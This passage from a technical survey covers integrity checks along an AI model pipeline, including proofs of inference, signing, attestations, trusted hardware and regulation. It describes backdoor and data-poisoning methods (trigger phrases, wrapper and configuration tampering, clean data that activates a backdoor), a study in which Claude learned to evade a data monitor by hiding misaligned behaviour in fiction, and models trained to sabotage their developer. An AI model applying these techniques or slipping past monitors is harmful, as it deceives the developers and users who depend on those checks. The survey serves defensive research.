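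Proving is still much slower than running the model. Proving tokens with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. These overheads may be acceptable for a few important answers, or for a test that the company runs once per release.

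Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of its 32-billion-weight model picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so a company that serves the original can't use a proof about this version to verify its answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes proving a random sample of the original calculations to within rounding error. This guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass, although cruder cheating, such as swapping in a cheaper model, would affect nearly all of it.

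Training is much harder to prove than inference. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it runs for longer, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 102 days, for a network with one forty-thousandth as many weights as FlashProve's. Another system, zkDL, is faster and proves a step on a network of similar size to Kaizen's in under a second, but that network is still far smaller than a large language model.

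Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that the obstacle is current methods, not the problem itself. In their design, the trainer commits to the training plan in advance and to intermediate results during the run, while observers record the traffic between machines. In June 2026 they estimated that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away, and listed 13 open problems.

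### Links that nobody has proved

A customer of S1 would ideally get a chain of proofs leading back to R. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, looked for such a chain and found no complete one. They recommend a separate proof for each stage, which takes the previous stage's commitments as inputs and ends with commitments to the current stage's outputs. This has the same structure as the chain of attestations from A(R) to A(Q1), with proofs in place of signed claims. A single proof covering every stage would be wasteful, because the company would have to prove the training again for every answer.

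The weakest link they found is from R to D, which involves selecting and converting the training data. Almost no system proves either step. If a model filtered the data, the company would need an inference proof for every message the model examined.

Training proofs also need to be linked to inference proofs. A training proof shows that the procedure produced some set of weights, and an inference proof shows that some set of weights produced the answer. Unless both refer to the same commitment, the company could train M1 properly and serve a different model. A shared commitment is difficult because the two kinds of proof often convert weights to whole numbers in different ways. ZKAudit links them, but only for small networks. Proofs that a company has removed someone's data from a model have the same problem, because they don't show that the company now serves the corrected version.

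FlashProve and Sable, the large inference systems of November 2026, do not prove how the original weights were produced, so these gaps remain. For open models, repeating earlier work can close one of them. Sable converts a model to whole numbers with a program that always gives the same result, so anyone with the original weights can repeat the conversion and recompute the commitment.

### Repetition, proof or trusted hardware?

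A company that doesn't want to rely on a stage's own records can also run the stage in a TEE, the isolating hardware described in the previous section.

| | Repetition | Mathematical proof | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust required | Recorded inputs, and at least one honest rebuilder | The cryptography, and equations that describe the right model | The chip maker, the firmware, and anyone who can touch the machine |
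| Cost | The whole job again for each rebuild | About 40 to 95 times the computation, for inference | Under 8% more training time in the tests of Atlas |
| What the checker has to see | All inputs, including the weights | A commitment, the public inputs and outputs, and the proof | A signed report and the expected measurement |
| Best suited to | Cleaning, format conversion, compression | Inference, and evaluation on short tests | Training of models that fit in protected memory |

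Repetition is the obvious choice for the cleaning script and for Q1, because both jobs take little compute and can produce identical bytes when rerun. A proof is worth the extra compute when the checker is an outsider who isn't allowed to see the weights, such as a customer of S1 or a regulator who wants to confirm a test score.

For training M1, a TEE is the most practical of the three, ideally with a few training segments repeated as a second check that doesn't depend on the chip maker. TEEs become less practical as models grow. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research workshop, notes that current TEEs are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. It also recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record physical tampering.

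## What harm can pass every integrity check?

S1 can still do harm even if every stage hashes its inputs and signs its record, nobody has tampered with the hardware, an outside rebuilder gets the same Q1, and every checkpoint compares every digest. A file that shapes S1's behaviour may never have been in the signed set, or the company may have signed every file when some were bad from the start. Signing more files fixes the first problem but not the second, because a signature on a poisoned dataset is just as valid as one on a clean dataset.

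### The files around the model

Users reach the model through a script called a wrapper, which puts their text into a template, sends it to the model and tidies up the answer. A configuration file holds the script's settings, which in S1 include the threshold of 0.5 at which the service blocks a message. If somebody changes the threshold to 0.99, S1 lets nearly everything through, but Q1's signature still verifies because Q1 hasn't changed.

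Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built a stealthier version in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. Their attacker takes a harmless model, edits the wrapper and the configuration file, and uploads the bundle again. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. The configuration file contains two digests, one of the marker (computed with a secret key) and one of the wrapper's text. At run time the wrapper recomputes both digests and alters the model's answer only if both match. The condition exists only in the combination of the two files, so a scanner that reads them one at a time has little to find, with no readable condition in the configuration file and no obvious trigger in the wrapper.

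Arif and colleagues tested this on fifteen models, using a harmless banner as the alteration. The condition behaved as designed every time, and the banner appeared in 90% to 100% of outputs. When they signed the weights but left the wrapper and configuration file unsigned, it still appeared in 73% to 82%. Signing the weights doesn't affect the wrapper, so the drop is odd. They attribute such variation to how outputs were displayed, parsed and filtered, so the safest reading is that partial signing didn't stop the attack. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the attack either, as accuracy on one sentiment benchmark only fell from 91.3% to 90.8%.

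They state that signing the whole release, including the wrapper and configuration, and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack by construction. They add that this is rare on open model hubs, where developers treat templates as files to edit. The defense works only if the user requires the original publisher's signature. An attacker can change the bundle, sign all of it under another name, and upload it, and a checkpoint that accepts any valid signature would accept it.

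The attack also has a practical weakness. Triggering the alteration requires some influence over the deployment, because the secret key has to reach the running program through its settings. Changing a threshold needs no key, though a careful reader might notice the change.

Arif and colleagues propose a run-time check for companies that have to keep their wrappers editable. It hashes the live wrapper, compares the result with a trusted digest, and logs which wrapper produced each answer. The check added less than 0.5% to response times. It ignores comments and extra spaces so that reformatting doesn't trigger it. In Python, however, indentation decides which lines a condition controls, so an attacker might change what a script does without changing this digest. Hashing the exact bytes is safer but requires a new signature after every edit.

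As with declared dependencies, anything that can change the output belongs in the signed manifest. For S1, that means the weights, tokenizer, template, wrapper and configuration, including the threshold.

### Bad data with a good signature

Even a complete manifest can't protect against the odd phrase if R already contained it when the collector signed the data, just as genuine signatures didn't protect users of the malicious TanStack packages.

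Tests tend to reveal poisoning that makes a model worse at everything. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a *trigger*, such as the phrase in batch 6. The poisoned examples may also look fine to a person. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "clean label attack" for poison that has to pass a manual check of its labels.

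*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, as researchers used to assume. That requirement would make attacks on large models impractical. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

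They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. Further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors only slowly.

These behaviours are simple, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. A gibberish filter would presumably have removed the 250 documents. Still, the experiments are good evidence that a large dataset is not protection in itself, and they suggest that spot checks are weak. If 250 of 100 million documents are bad, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of finding even one.

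The share of bad data does matter for some other kinds of harm. A model is *misaligned* if it pursues or encourages things its developers don't want, such as deceiving users. Training on one narrow kind of bad example can make a model misaligned on unrelated topics, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports training models on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. Broad misalignment appeared only once the malicious share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

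### Data that passed the screen

Screening training data before signing it can miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic by asking Claude for training data that would make a small research model misaligned without triggering a monitor much like the company's production ones. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

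The game was deliberately one-sided. The monitor is one of several defences, nobody deployed the resulting models, and an outside attacker wouldn't normally get to practise. But practice helps an attacker a great deal, for the same reason that an agent can pass a noisy test by repeating it. A company should therefore keep its screen private, limit how often a supplier can resubmit a rejected dataset, and log the rejections.

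### Harmless apart, harmful together

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a problem that a better screen wouldn't solve. They told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

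So the clean data activated the backdoor. The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training wasn't the cause. The same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where the trigger was a white patch in the corner of the image. Among the kinds of digits that the researchers had never poisoned, the patch made the classifier misread 9.8%. After they added 9,000 clean digits, it misread 60.5%.

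The likely explanation is about what the training can tell apart. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, and training finds it easier to link the German to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so nothing shows. The clean lists have the same task and no trace of the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this into a small regression model. With *nₚ* poisoned and *n_c* clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears when a question contains the trigger is

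*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*nₚ* + *c*/(*a* + *q n_c*))

Here *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (*a*) and to the name (*c*), and *c* is much larger than *a*. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned lists, *L* is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean lists. If the added data are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at about 3%.

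The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour, but it is weaker. In each training example, an assistant was told that only the grade matters and cheated on a grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When the cheating examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%.

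All of this evidence comes from datasets the researchers constructed and models with at most eight billion weights. It also seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. The fine-tuning sets Souly and colleagues used may explain the difference. For every poisoned request, those sets included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, so they always contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

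A checkpoint therefore can't rely on separate tests of each dataset. If the company trains on D together with a supplier's dataset, trial models trained on each dataset alone may behave well, and both results may have valid signatures, but neither result covers the mixture. The company has to test the mixture itself and bind the result to the digests of both datasets and the sampling rule. Eight batches can be combined in 255 ways, but the company needs to test only the combination it will use. Adding, removing or reweighting a batch invalidates the result.

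A trial on a small model takes less compute than a full run, but it isn't conclusive. Clarke and colleagues trained two language models on datasets of different sizes, and one needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor while the other needed a few thousand.

### Checking the content

A checkpoint can look at what is in the artifact as well as at its digest. The available checks cover different kinds of harm.

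**Data validation** looks for broken records, unusual text, suspicious duplicates and labels that don't fit. Suppose batch 6 holds 100,000 messages, and 300 of them contain the same odd phrase. A person who reads 500 at random has a 22% chance of missing all 300, and a single strange message with a wrong label looks like a labelling mistake. Software that compares batches does better because it can flag a phrase that occurs 300 times in one batch, always with the same label, and nowhere else. The attacker could respond by varying the wording or spreading the messages across batches.

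A language model can also judge the examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that, before training, rates a dataset on four factors thought to drive emergent misalignment, then flags individual rows for removal. The test for each row is whether a model trained on many rows like it would drift towards misalignment. The number lists written for Michael would rightly pass an equivalent test for German, because thousands of them had no effect on their own.

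**Safe file formats** store weights as plain data, which prevents attacks that hide code in pickle files. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that these formats reduce the problem but also move it, because the model's architecture, custom layers and preprocessing code then have to be distributed separately. The loading software can also have flaws. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras, a popular machine learning library, that let a model in its supposedly safe format run code when loaded, even with safe mode on.

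**Static scanning** checks a file for known dangerous patterns without running it. It takes little compute and catches known attacks, but someone has to write a rule for each pattern first. Hugging Face added rules for the Keras flaw after its disclosure, but other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later.

Stricter tools tend to raise false alarms. According to Digregorio and colleagues, PickleBall, a tool that limits what a pickle file can do as it loads, has a false-positive rate above 20%. A company that brings in 100 harmless pickle models a month would have to investigate about 20 of them. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found about one malicious model in 650,000, so staff could investigate false alarms for years without finding a malicious model.

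**Monitored loading** runs the model and observes what it does to the computer. Digregorio and colleagues built a system called RE-MOAT that records a program's requests to the operating system. Each phase of a model's use has a short list of expected actions. For example, loading should read the model's files but should not start another program or contact a server. The system treats any action not on the list as suspicious, so it needs no prior knowledge of the attack. It also covers attacks that start only once the model begins answering, which a check at loading time would miss.

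RE-MOAT was tested on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 working exploits, four of which used a flaw that had not yet been made public. It missed no attacks and raised no false alarms in these tests, though the paper's abstract says false alarms were close to zero. RE-MOAT protects the computer and does not cover poisoning. M1 would pass, because letting a harmful message through requires no unusual request to the operating system.

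**Backdoor detection** searches for a hidden trigger or its traces in the weights. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters before deployment. Another approach measures activity inside the model. In the experiments with different proportions of bad data, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that an internal feature linked to misaligned behaviour became active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while behavioural tests still gave the model a misalignment score of 0%. The feature is therefore a promising early warning, but before using it to block releases, a company would need to know how often it also becomes active in harmless models.

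**Behavioural evaluation** means questioning the finished model, or giving it tasks and observing what it does. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears.

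A check can score perfectly on a small test and still have a high error rate. If it catches all of *n* attacks, its true miss rate *p* could still be as high as the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. At that rate, a check would catch all *n* attacks one time in twenty. The same formula applies to false alarms.

| Check | Attacks missed | Miss rate could be as high as | False alarms | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
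|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored loading (Digregorio and colleagues) | 0 of 31 | 9% | 0 of 77,974 | 0.004% |
| Behavioural audit (Treutlein and colleagues) | 0 of 3 | 63% | 0 of 2 | 78% |

Even these limits are optimistic, because the formula treats every attack as an independent draw from the attacks a company will face, but 23 of the 31 exploits are based on eight known flaws. An attacker who has studied the check will also do better than one who hasn't, as Claude did against the monitor.

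Dataset records can help behavioural tests get closer to a hidden trigger. In the experiment with the cheating examples, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under a normal instruction, about the same as before training. Under an instruction that resembled the one in the poisoned data, the rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% before training. Testers therefore don't need the exact trigger. If the record for each dataset lists its distinctive features, such as a standard instruction, a template or a recurring name, they can include those features in their test questions. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but have not yet tested this.

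### Do the records at least name the source?

Supporters of provenance argue that records are useful even when they don't stop the poison, because they let a team trace the harm once somebody notices it. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors, but they argue that tight permissions limit the damage and good audit trails make later investigation faster and more reliable. Although they haven't measured the gain, the argument is convincing for batch 6, since a collector who recorded where each batch came from can name the supplier.

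More detailed records narrow the search further. If the record for a collection of 100 million web documents is only "web crawl, October", every document remains suspect. If it lists an address and a time for each document, a team that knows the trigger can search for it and get a list of pages. The pages alone don't identify who planted the trigger, since anyone can edit pages on many sites.

An incomplete manifest misdirects the search for a fault. If someone has changed the threshold in S1, the records lead back to Q1, M1, D and R, none of which is at fault. The team can still trace the fault to the service by elimination, because Q1 gives the right scores when they run it with the approved wrapper and settings. But no signed record shows what the threshold used to be or who changed it.

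Data that is harmful only in combination defeats the backward search altogether, because that search crosses off any ancestor that a good model shares. Suppose dataset P contains the poison, C is clean, and the company has trained a model on each and a third on both:

```
trained on P         behaves well     crosses off P
trained on C         behaves well     crosses off C
trained on P and C   has a backdoor   neither is left
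```

Retraining with one dataset left out doesn't identify the attacker either. Leaving out C removes the backdoor just as leaving out P does, so the honest supplier of C looks as guilty as the attacker. To tell them apart, the team has to know the trigger, which occurs in P but not in C, and search the text of both datasets for it.

That search needs the data as well as the records. A digest can prove which version of R the company trained on, but investigators can't search a digest for a phrase. If the company deleted R after training, to save space or protect its customers' privacy, investigators can use the records to identify the right dataset but can't read it.

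## Who uses these checkpoints, and what do standards and laws require?

Investigators can use records only if somebody made them, and records can prevent problems only if somebody also checks them and acts on the result. Signing a model, verifying its signature and refusing to load it if verification fails are separate jobs, though announcements about "model signing" often don't distinguish them. A hub may sign M1 without any user checking the signature, and a user who checks it may load M1 even if verification fails.

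### Who signs?

NVIDIA is the clearest example among model publishers. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OMS format. It adds the signature just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover the gap between training and publication that worries CoSAI. The signature also verifies only the publisher. For example, NVIDIA signed a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the weights are Meta's.

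Google has worked on signing models at Kaggle, a site it owns where people share models and datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is the industry body behind the OMS format. Its *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, but also calls the work there an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity and records the event in a transparency log. This would prevent a stranger from passing off a model as Meta's, but a model tampered with before the upload would still get a valid signature.

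There seems to be no recent count of signed models on Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing there, but before OMS existed.

Software registries have better figures. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the files uploaded that year included an attestation and more than 20% arrived through Trusted Publishing, the method Ultralytics used. Research software is further behind. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) cites an earlier hand count of 30 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects. Two published signed releases, one had an attestation, and none had a bill of materials.

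### Who verifies?

To check a model from NVIDIA's catalogue, a user installs a tool, downloads the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs a command. The instructions fetch the certificate from NVIDIA's own servers, so an attacker who controlled those servers could replace both the certificate and the model. Using a previously saved copy of the certificate protects against this. NVIDIA doesn't report how many users verify models. Nguyen and colleagues' study of model-loading code found no step that checked a model's origin, which suggests that few do.

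Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, directly tested 25 package managers, the programs that download and install libraries for ordinary software. The test routed their traffic through a server that inserted malicious code into the downloads, and the attack succeeded if a sample program ran the code. Only Go and vcpkg verified every package. Nine others did so if the project had a lockfile, which lists the exact versions and digests of its dependencies. Only Go checked signatures by default. Six others could check them after some configuration, nine had missing or incomplete verification code, and the remaining nine had no signatures to check.

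Pip, the standard installer for Python and so for most machine learning libraries, needed extra steps to enforce digests and had no complete way to verify signatures. The attestations on 17% of PyPI's uploads therefore do not protect someone who simply runs pip.

AI coding assistants now install many of these packages, and Shan tested whether they look at the evidence first. Shan prepared as many as nine copies of each of six research projects, with different evidence added: a valid signature, a signature from the wrong person, an attestation, a bill of materials, or all of these at once. Three models then had to install the software in 1,920 trials. The assistant opened one of the records before installing in nine trials, and it never ran a verification command. Three stronger models also verified nothing in a further 216 trials. Requiring approval for each command made no difference.

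The assistant was told only to install the software. An explicit instruction to check it might have changed the result, but people rarely give one. Shan concludes that the program that runs the assistant should do the check, which is consistent with the argument for keeping a checkpoint outside an agent's control.

### Who refuses?

Linux distributions have done all three jobs for decades. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines from source that vetted people upload, then sign the results. The installer accepts only packages with the distribution's signature. This works because one organisation controls the builder, the key and the installer. A model hub has no comparable control over how its files are made, because it accepts files from strangers who made them on their own computers.

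PyPI is less strict and accepts files that have no attestation. It does verify every attestation at upload and reject those that fail, a rule it adopted after finding many old signatures that neither it nor its users could verify (PyPI, 2024). Since November 2026, project pages have shown warnings when a release's provenance is incomplete or inconsistent, or has changed or disappeared since earlier releases. Many of these warnings have innocent explanations (PyPI, 2026), which is a fair reason not to block the files automatically. Someone who installs from the command line without visiting the page won't see the warnings.

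A company's checkpoint may fail to block what the company has decided to refuse. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how a contributor to Nx, a popular build tool, installed a malicious package in May 2026, 77 minutes after it was published. The project had set a seven-day waiting period for new packages, but it had also fixed its package manager at a version too old to support the setting, which that version ignored without warning. Credentials stolen in the attack contributed to a malicious Nx release a week later. A company can guard against this kind of failure by regularly sending its checkpoint a file that should be rejected.

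For machine learning pipelines, published examples of refusal are scarce. Mikhalev's cluster, which turned away a signed model over its licence, is one practitioner's demonstration. The pipeline that Sun and Evans presented at an OpenSSF event in October 2026 is closer to daily use, since they describe it as operational. They built it to close four gaps:

| Gap | What it means for M1 | What they used |
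|---|---|---|
| Fragmented lineage | No single place shows that M1 came from D and D from R | Marquez, which tracks the jobs that read and write each dataset |
| Unverifiable training environments | Nobody can confirm which software the training machine ran | Remote attestation, in which a machine proves its state to a verifier |
| Unsigned model artifacts | Anyone with write access can replace M1 | SLSA provenance, signed with Sigstore's tools |
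| Pipeline history that isn't tamper-evident | Someone can edit the log of the training run afterwards | Adapters that put logged events into signed tokens |

The tools already existed, and the new work is mainly in the adapters. The pipeline promotes a model based on its attestations, and its promotion decisions are reproducible. The published summary has no figures for models handled, refusals, false alarms or added delay. It is good evidence that a team can join these tools together, but little evidence of what the pipeline is like to work with.

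### What the guidance asks for

Much official and industry guidance now recommends parts of this defence, but none of it is legally binding. CoSAI's guidance is the most detailed on signing. Under it, producers sign every new version of a model, including fine-tuned and compressed ones. Hubs verify signatures between upload and download, and may reject models whose signatures are invalid or incomplete, or that contain files missing from the signed list. Consumers verify signatures at every phase and apply their own deployment policy, which might ban pickle files. CoSAI often writes "must" in this guidance but labels it as outside its standards work.

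CoSAI's three maturity levels are less demanding than that division of labour. Automated policy controls appear only at the third level, so a company could have an unbroken chain of signatures and reach the second level without ever rejecting a model.

OpenSSF's August 2025 guide, *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, divides the lifecycle into nine stages and lists security measures for each. It recommends continuous checks on changes to data scripts, model code and pipeline logic, with tests and policy enforcement at every stage. These measures come close to a checkpoint at every boundary, but they cover code more than the datasets and weights that pass between stages.

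Government guidance focuses on hashes and signatures. The 2023 guidelines for secure AI development from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners advise developers to share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends. The 2025 data security guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends signing the original data and every later revision. For datasets that are lists of web addresses, it also recommends that users recompute each file's hash on download and discard any file that doesn't match. This is the clearest instruction to fail closed in any of these documents, and it would defeat the expired-domain attack as long as the hashes themselves were genuine. RAND's lifecycle guide is also advisory.

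### What the law requires

The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. S1 only filters customer messages, so these rules probably would not apply to it.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically over its lifetime. These logs cover the running system, so they resemble S1's usage logs more than the training record for M1. The technical documentation that the Act requires is closer to a stage's record. It must describe where the training data came from and how the provider labelled and cleaned them, and it must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The Act does not require these reports to include a digest of the tested weights, so a signed report could describe an earlier version of the model.

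Article 15 calls for cybersecurity measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. A provider could comply by adding a checkpoint before training, or by other means. The Act does contain one compulsory gate, a conformity assessment, which the provider must complete before putting a high-risk system on the market and again after a substantial modification. For most uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

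These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers therefore have to check which date now applies to them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products sold in the EU. As Shan notes, it requires a machine-readable bill of materials, and its reporting duties began in September 2026. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The bill of materials must cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could comply while leaving out most of the packages those dependencies pull in.

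Two of the Act's other requirements are more relevant to checkpoints. Manufacturers must protect programs and configuration from unauthorised changes, and must exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components. A manufacturer that downloaded a model without checking where it came from would have trouble showing diligence, but the Act doesn't prescribe signatures or a check between stages. The Act would cover an app sold with Q1 inside, but usually not a purely hosted service such as S1.

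*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a technical standard for signed evidence covering the whole chain, from training data through quantization and deployment to each answer. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, was due to expire on 2 October, and Liu and Tsai cite a second version from August. "Standards Track", the label on the draft, is the status its author hopes it will reach. Internet-Drafts last six months at most, and under the standard notice, as printed in *AIR v1* (2026), another such draft, they may be cited only as "work in progress". Even if the IETF adopted the proposal, companies could ignore it unless a law or contract referred to it.

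| Text | Force | Documentation | Checkpoint between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with dates under revision | Data origins, signed test reports, operating logs | Not required, but one assessment before sale |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law, mostly from December 2027 | Bill of materials | Not required, but due diligence on components |
| CoSAI, OpenSSF, RAND and government guidance | Advice | Varies, often hashes and signatures | Recommended in places |
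| Sharif's draft | Work in progress | Signed evidence for every stage | No obligation |

### What holds adoption back

Signing is easy to postpone because it appears to achieve nothing until there is an attack. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, reports being asked several times in a month what a signature adds when a lockfile already contains the digest. The digest shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody locked it, but not whether it was the right file then.

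Managing signing keys used to be a major burden for maintainers, but short-lived certificates remove most of it. According to Sigstore's account of the launch of attestations on PyPI, projects that already used Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub job got attestations without changing anything. Sigstore also reports that just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects were soon publishing them. Companies that sign with their own long-lived keys still have to manage those keys.

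The tools remain awkward to use. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that identified complex implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles. Machine learning adds two difficulties. OpenSSF's guide observes that data scientists know much less about security, on average, than software developers do, and the files are very large. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls real-time signing and checking at every stage impractical on ordinary processors, because a model must be hashed and signed again after each change. The paper proposes a faster method, and its judgement may be too pessimistic for a company that hashes in parallel and changes its models once a week.

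**Confidentiality** is harder to solve with engineering. Spoczynski and colleagues note that regulators want more transparency from model vendors, who also need to protect their data and intellectual property. Competitors who read a full record for M1 would learn which data the company bought and how it filtered them. Public infrastructure can make this worse. When npm introduced provenance in 2023, it supported only packages built from public source code.

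Some **suppliers sign nothing**. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the value of provenance depends on how widely the ecosystem adopts it, and none of the 198 popular compressed models that Liu and Tsai examined came with a complete record. CoSAI proposes that checkpoints fall back on weaker checks when a supplier provides little evidence. This lets work continue, but it also gives an attacker a reason to delete attestations to get the weaker checks. A company can prevent this by recording what each supplier normally provides. It can then quarantine an unsigned model from a publisher that has never signed, but refuse one from NVIDIA, which normally signs its models.

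*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* found that a registry's own policy affected signing more than news of attacks or new engineering standards did. Mandates increased the number of signatures, dedicated tools improved their quality, and maintainers who began signing tended to continue. A signing requirement at Hugging Face would therefore probably lead more suppliers to sign than another guidance document would. It wouldn't make anyone check the signatures, though. Maven Central, the main registry for Java libraries, has required signatures for years, but in Ryan's tests Maven didn't verify them unless the user had configured it to.
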